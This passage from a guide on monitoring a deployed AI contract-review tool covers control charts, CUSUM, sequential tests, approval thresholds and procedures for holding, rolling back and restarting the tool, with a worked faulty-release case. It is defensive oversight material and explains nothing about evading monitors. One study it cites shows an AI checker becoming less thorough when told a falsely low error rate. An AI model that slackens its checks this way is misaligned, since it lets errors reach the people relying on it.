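A control chart compares a process with its own past, so it can't show that a defect rate was too high from the start. *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, part of an online textbook on quality control, gives an example from a factory that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice. Inspectors checked 50 cans every half hour. Excluding two samples with known causes (an inexperienced temporary operator and a new batch of cardboard), an average of 21.5% of the cans were defective. The engineers considered the process stable, but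 managers agreed that the rate was far too high. After the engineers adjusted the machine, the process was stable at about 11%, which was still unacceptable.

Each measure needs a statistical limit, based on how much it normally varies, and a level limit, based on what happens when people act on wrong findings. The textbook advises against drawing both on the same chart because doing so would be misleading.

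### A limit set by consequences

A level limit follows from what findings are worth and what mistakes cost. Suppose a correct finding from the invented tool is worth $30 on average. A wrong finding that people override wastes $10 of their time, and one that they accept costs $400, perhaps because the company reopens negotiations over a sound clause. At the normal catch rate of 70%, the average wrong finding costs 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $400 = $127. Running the tool and supervising it costs another $10 per finding. If e is the share of findings that are wrong:

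net value per finding = (1 − e) × $30 − e × $127 − $10

This reaches zero when e = (30 − 10) / (30 + 127), or about 12.7%. If wrong findings that cite real evidence stay at 5% of all findings, the unsupported-finding rate can rise from 5% to about 7.7% before the tool stops being worth using.

The limit depends heavily on the reviewers' catch rate. If that rate halves to 35%, the average wrong finding costs $263.50 and the highest acceptable share of wrong findings falls to 6.8%. The tool's normal 10% would then be too high, even though the tool has not changed. A team should recalculate the limit whenever seeded errors show that the catch rate has moved.

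An average can also hide rare but expensive errors, so if one kind of wrong finding could cost $100,000, it needs its own, stricter limit. IHI recommends monitoring riskier tools more intensively and setting thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether a tool should stay in use.

One week's audit is rarely enough to tell whether the unsupported-finding rate is acceptable. If 20 of 200 audited findings are unsupported, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, which includes the 7.7% limit. If 80 of 800 are unsupported over four weeks, the interval runs from 8.1% to 12.3%, entirely above the limit.

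### Control limits for a proportion

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. Factories have used these charts for about a century. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed them for medical AI, where monitoring of any kind is still uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

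The limits for a proportion come from the arithmetic of coin tosses. Suppose people make n decisions in a week and each has the same chance p of being an override, independently of the others. The number of overrides then has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², so the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side of the baseline:

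control limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an override rate of 11.5% on 800 decisions, the standard deviation is √(0.115 × 0.885 / 800), or 1.13 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the rate are 8.1% and 14.9%, so 120 or more overrides, or 64 or fewer, would trigger an alarm.

If the weekly rates follow a bell curve, a stable process falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 weeks. Using three standard deviations is a convention, and SAS's software manual, *PCHART Statement*, also describes an option to choose the probability of a false alarm and calculate the limits from it.

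The lower limit can detect the fall to 8.0% that occurs when the catch rate halves and the tool stays the same. Because 8.0% is just below the limit, roughly half of the following weeks would set off an alarm. Low readings can also reveal other failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of 17 AI algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where weekly runs fell to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm.

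A small sample may have no usable lower limit. For an unsupported-finding rate of 5%, the formula gives a lower limit above zero only if the team audits more than 171 findings a week. With 200, the lower limit is 0.4%, so a week with no unsupported findings would set off an alarm. A rate of zero might mean the checkers had stopped looking properly.

### Choosing the baseline period

The team has to estimate p in the formula from the baseline period. The textbook recommends at least 25 samples. If a sample falls outside the limits and the team finds a cause it can prevent in future, the team removes that sample and recalculates.

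An AI tool's model may change before a 25-week baseline is complete. The invented tool could use 25 working days instead, with 160 decisions a day. The daily limits would be much wider, at 3.9% and 19.1%, but still narrow enough to reveal a sudden failure that pushed the override rate to 39%. The 4,000 decisions in those 25 days would also give a less precise average rate, to within about one percentage point, compared with 0.4 points for 25 weeks.

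The baseline should come from ordinary use. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) charted how much staff at a Dutch hospital edited AI-drawn organ outlines for radiotherapy. Staff tended to edit more during the tests before launch, probably because they took extra care, although the differences were not statistically significant. Limits based on those tests could have made normal editing look like a decline in checking, so the hospital used data from live work.

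### How sample size affects the wait

A larger sample narrows the limits, so an alarm comes sooner. The table gives exact binomial probabilities for a tool whose unsupported-finding rate doubles from 5% to 10% and stays there.

| Findings audited each week | Upper limit | Unsupported findings needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.2% | 8 | 12% | 8.2 weeks |
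| 100 | 11.5% | 12 | 30% | 3.4 weeks |
| 200 | 9.6% | 20 | 53% | 1.9 weeks |
| 400 | 8.3% | 34 | 86% | 1.2 weeks |

If the team audits 50 findings a week, the new rate of 10% is well inside the limits, so the alarm will go off only in an unusually bad week. The chance that this takes more than 16 weeks is about one in eight. Until then, the tool produces 50 extra unsupported findings a week, or about 410 over the average wait, compared with about 94 if the team audits 200 findings a week.

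The number of findings checked between the decline and the alarm is similar in every row, at roughly 340 to 460, so a smaller audit mainly spreads the same work over more weeks. It does save effort while the tool is working well, which should be most of the time.

Narrower limits also detect drift sooner, but they cause more false alarms. If the team audits 50 findings and sets the limit at two standard deviations, six unsupported findings trigger an alarm. The average time to detect drift falls from 8.2 weeks to 2.6, but a stable tool now sets off a false alarm about every 26 weeks instead of every six years.

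van Acht and colleagues chose two standard deviations to make their charts more sensitive. In six months they logged 3,093 AI-drawn outlines and flagged 93 as outliers, of which 12 turned out to be human errors. They also looked for runs of nine points on the same side of the average and found 16. Four of these involved the upper arm bone after a software upgrade, when the moving average went outside its limits. Staff noticed the same decline in their daily work. The other 12 runs were temporary. This is good evidence that charts of human edits can detect a real decline, but the study did not measure how many declines the charts missed.

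A level limit can fall inside the control limits. Under the earlier assumptions, the tool is no longer worth its cost at an unsupported-finding rate of 8%. But at that rate, a weekly audit of 200 findings has only about an 18% chance of exceeding the control limit of 9.6%. A team that needs to detect such a small change quickly has to audit more findings or combine several weeks of results.

### Adding up small shifts

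An ordinary control chart tests each week separately, so five weeks slightly above average don't trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly amounts above average. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects the monitoring of language models to the field of change detection, including E. S. Page's work in 1954. The aim of change detection is to detect a change as quickly as possible while controlling false alarms.

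*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives the calculation. Each week's rate becomes a score y, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations. The sum is then:

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the team wants to detect. Subtracting it keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the sum. The sum can't fall below zero, so good weeks don't offset a later decline. With k = 0.5, an alarm occurs when the sum exceeds 5. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls in y.

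An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) works similarly. Each new value might be 20% of this week's rate plus 80% of the previous value, so older weeks gradually lose influence. The EWMA's upper limit for the override rate settles at about 12.6%.

In this example, the invented tool's override rate rises slightly in week 2.

| Week | Overrides out of 800 | Override rate | y | CUSUM | EWMA |
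|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 11.3% | −0.22 | 0 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 101 | 12.6% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 108 | 13.5% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 97 | 12.1% | 0.55 | 1.82 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 111 | 13.9% | 2.11 | 3.43 | 12.4% |
| 6 | 103 | 12.9% | 1.22 | 4.15 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 109 | 13.6% | 1.88 | 5.53 | 12.7% |

Both the CUSUM and the EWMA raise an alarm in week 7, although no week comes near the ordinary limit of 14.9%. The CUSUM was last at zero in week 1, which suggests that the change began around week 2. The team can check its log for a new prompt or model version from about then.

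The table below lists the textbook's average wait for an alarm for shifts of different sizes, with each shift converted into an override rate for the invented tool. The first row is the average time between false alarms.

| New override rate | Shift in standard deviations | Ordinary chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 0 | 370 weeks | 465 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 12.1% | 0.5 | 155 weeks | 38 weeks | 40 weeks |
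| 12.6% | 1 | 44 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 13.8% | 2 | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 14.9% | 3 | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than an ordinary chart and large ones slightly more slowly, so it makes sense to run both. After a repair, the team can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero in case the repair did not work. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, and shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 weeks to 430.

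The same table shows that if the true baseline is 12.1% but the team has estimated it as 11.5%, the CUSUM will set off a false alarm every 38 weeks on average, because it cannot distinguish a wrong baseline from a real shift. With only 25 days of baseline data, an error almost that large would be common. The textbook describes how to widen the limits to allow for this uncertainty. For a baseline of 100 observations, the method raises the EWMA's standard-deviation multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38.

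These figures also assume a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the team expects only two or three unsupported findings in a sample of 50. The international standard *Control charts* (ISO, 2021) includes procedures for counts. The team can also simulate thousands of periods without drift and choose a limit that few of them cross.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used the simulation approach for two commercial tools that read chest X-rays. With older X-rays from two UK hospital groups, they built two CUSUM charts for each abnormality a tool could report. A statistical model predicted how often the tool should report it, given each patient's age and sex. One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a report, and the other a halving. They ran 5,000 simulations of a stable tool for each abnormality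 and set the limits so that about 5% of the simulations gave a false alarm.

They also charted how often eight clinicians accepted the AI's output. At one site, a statistical model of all four readers' combined decisions showed acceptance rising from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, so rejections fell from 29% to 17%, but no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limits. Each reader had judged only 180 cases, and one was moving in the opposite direction. Charts for individual reviewers can therefore miss a change that shows in their combined decisions. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the readers were right to accept more.

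### False alarms over many charts

A weekly chart with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each week will produce one about every seven years, but teams rarely run only one chart. A team with 12 such charts should expect 12 × 52 × 0.0027 = 1.7 false alarms a year. If real declines occur twice a year and the charts detect both, nearly half of all alarms will be false. With limits at two standard deviations, the same 12 charts would produce about 28 false alarms a year, and people would soon stop investigating them.

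In the study of chest X-ray tools, the charts signaled a change for three abnormalities with one tool and for one abnormality with the other. Neither vendor had updated its model during the study, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance because they did not correct for the number of charts. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 charts would produce one on average. The system at the second site had also deleted the raw data after 30 days, which made further investigation difficult. A team should keep its data for longer than it might take to notice and investigate an alarm.

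The usual correction is to widen the limits. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 0.27% a week across 12 charts, each needs limits at about 3.7 standard deviations. Wider limits make real declines harder to detect. With 200 findings audited, the chance of noticing a doubled unsupported-finding rate in a given week falls from 53% to about 35%.

It is often better to let only a few charts set off alarms, such as those for the override rate, the unsupported-finding rate, recall on planted problems and coverage. Charts for individual reviewers or kinds of contract can then help explain those alarms.

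### Checking the data repeatedly

Repeatedly testing a growing set of data also causes false alarms. Suppose the team adds each week's audit to all the earlier ones and tests whether the combined results differ from the baseline at the usual 5% significance level. For a stable tool, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one rises to about 19% within ten weekly tests and 32% within 50.

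Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. One such test keeps a running ratio of how well two explanations fit the data, such as unsupported-finding rates of 10% and 5%. Each unsupported finding multiplies the ratio by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and each supported finding multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator that uses such a ratio to judge whether an AI model's answer is going wrong while the model is still working on it. The alarm threshold is 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever getting a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20, however often anyone checks.

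If 5 of every 50 findings are unsupported, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.8 a week. Starting from 1, it passes 20 in the third week.

The sequential test is less suitable for a tool that has worked well for a long time. At the normal rate of 5%, the ratio shrinks by more than half each week. After six months, it would be so small that it would take about 24 bad weeks to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this because it never falls below zero, but it lacks the guarantee, since any CUSUM will eventually produce a false alarm. The sequential test therefore works best for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether last Monday's release made the tool worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a related test, based on human labels, to distinguish a change in an AI system from a change in the judge model that scores it.

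### Weeks that vary more than the formula allows

The formula for control limits assumes that every decision is independent and has the same chance of being an override. Real decisions often come in clusters. If one supplier sends 40 contracts with the same unusual clause, the tool may make the same mistake 40 times. The override rate then varies more than the formula predicts, even though the tool has not changed.

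*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a common correction. The team calculates a score for each week by subtracting the baseline from that week's rate and dividing by the standard deviation the formula gives for that week. It then averages the absolute differences between consecutive scores and divides by 1.128. If the formula is right, the result is close to 1. An average difference of 1.69 would give a result of 1.5, so the limits should be 1.5 times as wide. The override rate's limits would change from 8.1% and 14.9% to 6.4% and 16.6%. Without the correction, the rate would fall outside its limits by chance in about 4.6% of weeks instead of 0.27%.

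Correcting for extra variation can greatly reduce the number of apparent outliers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared hospitals' results using national audit data on heart patients. Several hospitals looked like outliers at first, but after the correction, only one stood out as worse than expected and one as better.

Wider limits can also hide a problem that the team could fix. If the extra variation comes from a changing mix of contracts, using the adjusted override rate described earlier will remove some of it and keep the chart sensitive to drift.

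The number of decisions can vary too. In a holiday week with only 200, the limits should widen to 4.7% and 18.3%, so an override rate of 16% would not be unusual. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) gives an example from a Danish children's diabetes clinic. The average blood sugar measure for April 2020 appeared to be above its control limit, but the clinic had seen far fewer patients than usual because of the Covid-19 lockdown. Once the limits allowed for this, the result was within them.

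### Decisions that arrive late

Waiting 14 days for late decisions makes the override rate more accurate, but it adds two weeks to every detection time in the tables above. The team can get an earlier warning by comparing each week with previous weeks at the same age. Suppose that three days after a week ends, people have normally decided on 480 of its findings and overridden 14% of them, because obvious mistakes are quick to reject. The baseline for a three-day-old week is then 14%, with limits of 9.2% and 18.8%. Comparing the early figure with the final baseline of 11.5% would make every recent week look worse than it was.

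This works only if reviewers keep responding at about the same speed. If they fall behind, the first decisions may contain an even larger share of obvious mistakes, so the team should check the response rate before treating a high early figure as a decline. Disputes with suppliers arrive too late for this kind of alarm, but they can help check whether the level limit was right.

### The population stability index

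Some monitoring tools also report a population stability index, or PSI, which measures how much the mix of incoming work has changed. It requires no human decisions, so it is available immediately. The team sorts the work into categories and adds up:

PSI = sum over categories of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

In this example, the share of software licenses among the invented tool's 500 weekly contracts doubles.

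| Kind of contract | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Services | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Leases | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Software licenses | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.098 |

By custom, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value means the population has changed materially. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and these thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. Lenders used the index to check whether new borrowers still resembled those used to build a scoring model. The underlying formula goes back to work by Jeffreys in the 1940s.

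The marks are the same for every sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering how often this leads to false alarms or missed changes. If the true mix stays the same, the PSI multiplied by the number of items averages about one less than the number of categories. For the 500 contracts, that average would be 3, and chance would push the product above 16 only about once in 1,000 weeks. The actual product is 0.098 × 500 = 49, so the mix has clearly changed, even though the PSI is just below the first mark.

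In small samples, by contrast, the PSI can reach 0.25 by chance. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 items from ten equally likely categories, with no change in the true mix, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them. They also object that the PSI rarely reaches 0.25 in large samples after a moderate shift. This objection is less convincing, because the true PSI for their simulated shift was 0.1, so a precise estimate should stay below 0.25.

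Their alternative starts with a tolerance, the largest change a company will accept, such as five percentage points in any category. It then tests whether the real change is larger, using a threshold that depends on the number of items and categories. For the invented tool, the team could choose the tolerance by checking how much a different mix would alter the share of wrong findings.

A new kind of contract needs a separate alert, because its baseline share is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The Mayo Clinic's system similarly sends an alert when a new scanner model appears.

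The PSI measures changes in the mix of incoming work, so it can't show whether the reviews have become worse. If a faulty prompt doubles the number of wrong findings while the same kinds of contract keep arriving, the PSI stays near zero. A high PSI may be harmless if the tool handles the new mix just as well. The PSI is most useful for deciding where to audit next. In the example, the team could check extra findings on software licenses before people have acted on enough such findings to move the override rate.

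## Approving thresholds and placing reviews on hold

When a control chart shows that a measure has crossed its limit, someone has to decide whether people should keep relying on the tool while the company investigates. Crossing an alarm threshold starts an investigation, and crossing a hold threshold triggers a review hold, which suspends some or all use of the tool's output until the tool meets named conditions. Both thresholds work better if the company agrees beforehand who will act on them and how.

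### What an approved threshold contains

A threshold's record should contain enough detail for a newcomer to calculate the same figure and know how to respond to it. This example record covers the invented tool's unsupported-finding rate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Unsupported-finding rate, under version 3 of the labeling rule |
| Denominator | 200 findings a week, drawn at random from all findings |
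| Data source | Experts' labels |
| Baseline period | 25 weeks of ordinary use, average 5% |
| Alarm threshold | 20 or more unsupported in a week |
| Hold threshold | 80 or more among the latest 800, or 30% of one type of finding (at least 40 checked) |
| Reason | Alarm: outside the control limits. Hold: above about 7.7%, the tool costs more than it is worth |
| Owner | Head of contracts, with a named deputy |
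| Action | Alarm: check the data within one working day. Hold: suspend the affected type, or everything if the fault is not confined to one type |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, prompt, search method or labeling rule changes |

The hold threshold allows for random variation in the unsupported-finding rate. When 80 of 800 findings are unsupported, the 95% Wilson interval is entirely above the acceptable 7.7%, and when 12 of 40 findings of one type are unsupported, the interval starts at 18%.

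Official limits can be much less detailed. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model for the UK public sector, allows unsupported claims in at most 10% of tests for low-risk services, 5% for medium-risk, 2% for high-risk and 1% for critical ones. A service that exceeds its limit must pause. The table of limits does not specify a sample size, which matters a great deal. If the invented tool had a limit and a true rate of 5%, it would exceed the limit in about 42% of weekly audits of 200 findings.

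The company should approve the record before the data arrive, because people can nearly always find a reason to discount a bad result afterwards. Suppose the team reconsiders borderline labels only in bad weeks, and usually changes two from unsupported to supported. An alarm then requires 22 findings initially labelled unsupported, instead of 20. If the tool's true rate has doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm in a given week falls from 53% to 35%.

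*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that thresholds chosen on one set of data often fail on the next. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold above which an answer could stand without human review, then tested it unchanged on the other half. Of the thresholds that just met the reliability target on the first half, only 46% passed on the second. Aiming five percentage points higher raised this to 95%. Passing required the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the target, so many borderline thresholds would have failed anyway. A policy changed after a failed test needs to be tested on new cases, as does a prompt tuned on a frozen test set.

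The team that tunes the tool knows it best and should propose the limits. But it should not loosen them alone, because looser limits make its own work look better. CDDO's model lets departments set stricter limits but requires approval from an AI governance board for looser ones. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns of conflicts of interest between people who develop models and those who validate them. It recommends "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. In a small company, one manager from another department might fill this role. Anyone on the team should be free to tighten a limit or ask for a hold.

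### When the model or prompt changes

When the model or prompt changes, the team must either show that the old baseline still holds or set a new one. A small sample is not enough to show that the old baseline holds. If experts check 100 findings from the new version and 5 are unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the unsupported-finding rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the new version could be much worse than the old one. If 20 of 400 are unsupported, the interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, which is within the acceptable range. The old limits can then stay in place while the team collects a longer baseline.

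An improved version of the tool needs new limits too. If only 2% of its findings are unsupported, the rate could more than double without looking unusual on a chart built around 5%.

Under the rules Chatrath and colleagues propose, the amount of new testing depends on what has changed. A team that changes only its target or cost estimates can recalculate from existing records. If it changes the scoring rule, it can rescore old output, provided the log contains everything needed to apply the new rule. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, it has to run the system again.

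Suppliers may change an AI model without asking. For critical services, CDDO's model requires the service to halt until it passes its tests again and the senior responsible owner signs it off. For low-risk services, its table requires only that someone notify the owner, but a separate rule for all services sets a "presumption to pause" after any change by a supplier. A department with a low-risk tool would have to decide which rule applies. It can't apply either rule to an unannounced change until someone detects it.

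### The steps of a hold

1. **Alarm.** A measure crosses its threshold and the software notifies the owner.
2. **Data check.** Someone confirms that the change is real and not the result of missing records, a new labeling rule or an updated judge model.
3. **Decision.** A named person decides what to suspend and writes down why.
4. **Narrowing or suspension.** The software stops showing or using the affected output.
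5. **Look-back.** People recheck work that the tool reviewed after the last good point.
6. **Repair.** The team fixes the fault or returns to an earlier release.
7. **Release test.** The repaired version meets conditions that the company set beforehand.
8. **Restart.** The tool returns gradually, with extra checks at first.

The data check needs a deadline, or it can be used to delay the decision. Whoever rechecks the labels should see a mix of supported and unsupported findings without the original verdicts, because rechecking just the unsupported ones can only lower the unsupported-finding rate.

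The last good point is the latest time with strong evidence that the tool was working, which may be well before the alarm. One passed audit is not strong enough evidence, because a weekly audit of 200 findings has a 47% chance of missing a doubled unsupported-finding rate. If the team knows which release caused the fault, it can start from that release. Otherwise, it can use the week when the CUSUM began to rise, or the last good result on planted problems.

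A hold does not have to stop everything.

| Hold on | What stops | What continues | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Work passing without a human reviewer | People still see all findings | Recall or coverage has fallen |
| One type of finding | Findings of that type | All other findings | The errors are concentrated in one type |
| All output | Every finding and verdict | The tool can run unseen, for testing | The fault could be anywhere, or one error could do great harm |

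If recall falls, the urgent step is to stop automatically approving work when the tool reports no findings. Hiding the findings it does report would not address the problems it missed, and those findings may still be useful to the people who take over the review. If the tool instead produces many false findings, a hold on automatic approval would leave reviewers reading the same bad output.

### How much testing is enough to restart

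Some errors should almost never happen, such as a finding that quotes another company's confidential contract. If such an error has a true rate of q, the chance that n audited findings are all free of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives a simple approximation:

clean audits needed ≈ 3 / q

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this rule to work out when people could safely stop checking an AI's drafts. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, a team needs about 150 audits with no errors. For 0.5%, it needs about 600. A tool fails if the audits find a single error, so the rule suits only errors whose normal rate is close to zero. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass 150 audits 86% of the time, but one with a rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

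Ordinary unsupported findings need a different test. At its normal rate of 5%, the invented tool would have no unsupported findings in 150 audits only about once in 2,200 attempts, so the hold would effectively be permanent. The team could instead audit 300 findings and accept up to 21 unsupported ones.

| True unsupported-finding rate | Passes if none of 150 is unsupported | Passes if at most 21 of 300 are |
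|---|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 0.05% | 95% |
| 8% | Less than 0.001% | 30% |
| 10% | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

These figures assume that findings fail independently. A tool with an 8% rate, slightly worse than the company can accept, still passes three times in ten, so the audits have to continue after the restart. Repeating the test also weakens it. A tool with a 10% rate has about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so each new attempt should follow a real repair and use fresh findings.

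### One faulty release

On a Monday, the team behind the invented tool puts release 14 into service. It includes a new search component that looks up the earlier contract with the same supplier, but sometimes fetches the wrong company's contract when two suppliers have similar names. The team had run release 14 on its frozen test set, but those cases came with the earlier contract already attached, so the test never used the search component.

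About 200 of the tool's 1,000 weekly findings compare a contract with an earlier one. Normally 10 of these are unsupported, but now 80 are, which raises the overall unsupported-finding rate from 5% to 12%.

The next Monday, the weekly audit shows 25 unsupported findings among 200, which sets off the alarm. A second expert relabels a mix of 40 findings without seeing the first labels and agrees on 39. The mix of contracts is normal. When the team splits the audit by type, 17 of the 41 comparison findings are unsupported (41%), but only 8 of the other 159 are (5%). At the end of that day, the head of contracts suspends comparison findings and asks the lawyers to make the comparisons by hand.

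This choice costs less than the alternatives. At the average of $127 per wrong finding calculated earlier, the 70 extra unsupported findings would cost about $8,900 a week. Comparing 500 contracts by hand at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, or $5,000 at $60 an hour. Suspending all output would mean reading every contract in full, which at half an hour each would take 250 hours, or $15,000. This would add little benefit because the other findings are as good as usual.

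The tool was last known to be working properly on the Friday before release 14. It has since reviewed 600 contracts and made about 240 comparison findings. Nobody has responded to 48 of these, so the team withdraws them. People have accepted about 126, of which around 23 are unsupported. Rechecking all 126 at six minutes each takes just under 13 hours. Rechecking will not reveal price rises that the tool missed because it compared against the wrong earlier contract, so the team also has to rerun the 600 contracts on the repaired version.

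The team fixes the mix-ups by matching suppliers on registration number instead of name. It runs the new release on 750 recent contracts, including those 600, and gets 300 comparison findings. Experts find 13 of them unsupported, well within the limit of 21. All 300 cite the right supplier's contract, which puts the rate of mix-ups below 1% with 95% confidence. The test takes about 30 hours. The team turns comparison findings back on for a quarter of contracts the following Monday and for all contracts a week later. It also adds cases to its frozen set in which the tool has to search for the earlier contract itself.

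When the findings return, reviewers should be told the measured error rate, not just that the problem is fixed. Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions put the error rate at a tenth of its true level, the model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Lijo did not test people, but the automation bias experiments make a similar reaction in people plausible.

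### Who does the work during a hold

A hold moves work to people, and its benefit depends on how well they do it:

reliability = share accepted automatically × accuracy of those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Suppose a tool's verdicts are right 80% of the time and the company needs 85%. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, they must review a third of the cases. If they are right 90% of the time, they must review half, and at 86% they must review more than four-fifths. If reviewers are right less than 85% of the time, the company cannot reach its target however many cases they review. The share can be lower if the tool's confidence helps identify the cases it got wrong.

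Chatrath and colleagues calculated this for their 16 systems at 31 reliability targets, from the systems' actual answers and stated confidence.

| Assumed accuracy of human review | Average share of cases sent to people |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

At 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person. The study found that the answer depends strongly on the assumption, but no clinicians reviewed the cases, so it could not determine which assumption is right. A company can replace the assumption with its own measurements from seeded errors and second reviews.

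The company should measure reviewers' performance under the conditions of a hold and include staffing in its plan for one. If the hypothetical tool stops completely, reading the 500 contracts each week will take 250 hours and occupy more than six full-time lawyers. If the company can spare only three, they can read 240 contracts, and the other 260 must wait or go ahead unreviewed. If the three had to read all 500, they would have less than 15 minutes for each contract, just when the company relied most on their accuracy.

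### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to suspend an AI system. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which can include medical devices and tools that assess job applicants, but usually not to an ordinary contract checker. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee them. An organization that has reason to think a system may present a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. *Article 14* adds that overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system.

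Users must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the invented tool, because the problems it misses lead to disputes after nine months on average.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so replacing the model could bring an old tool under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

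The start date is less clear for providers, which must set up their own monitoring under Article 72 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left the Act's general application date unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applying to providers of some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2027 and 2028, so the monitoring duty may have little practical effect before then.

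US rules leave more to the organization. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends having a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that do not perform as intended, and making someone responsible for doing so. The framework sets no numerical limits.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, describes how a medical device manufacturer can get planned changes authorized in advance. The plan sets out the changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, but it must set the pass criteria before it has the test results.

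On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued guidance that replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore review tools built on language models. Banks should still choose suitable controls for them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative ones.

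CDDO's model has the most specific triggers of these documents. For example, a service should pause if nobody acts on a drift alert for more than one monitoring cycle. A named person must be able to pause or roll back the AI, and teams should rehearse a rollback.

### Automatic holds and human decisions

An automatic hold takes effect without anyone having to read an email or admit that a release has failed. It works best when software can reliably calculate the measure that triggers it and a mistaken hold would do little harm. Automatic approval is a good candidate because suspending it only returns work to the people who would otherwise have done it.

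Having a person decide makes more sense when a false alarm would waste a lot of work. Twelve charts produce an average of 1.7 false alarms a year. If each one stopped all output for a week, people would spend about 425 hours a year reading contracts unnecessarily. A person can also recognize a harmless cause, such as a supplier's new template. However, waiting for a decision adds 100 contracts to the look-back for each working day in this example. A reasonable compromise is to suspend automatic approval at once and give the owner four working hours to decide on the rest, with a hold as the default if nobody answers.

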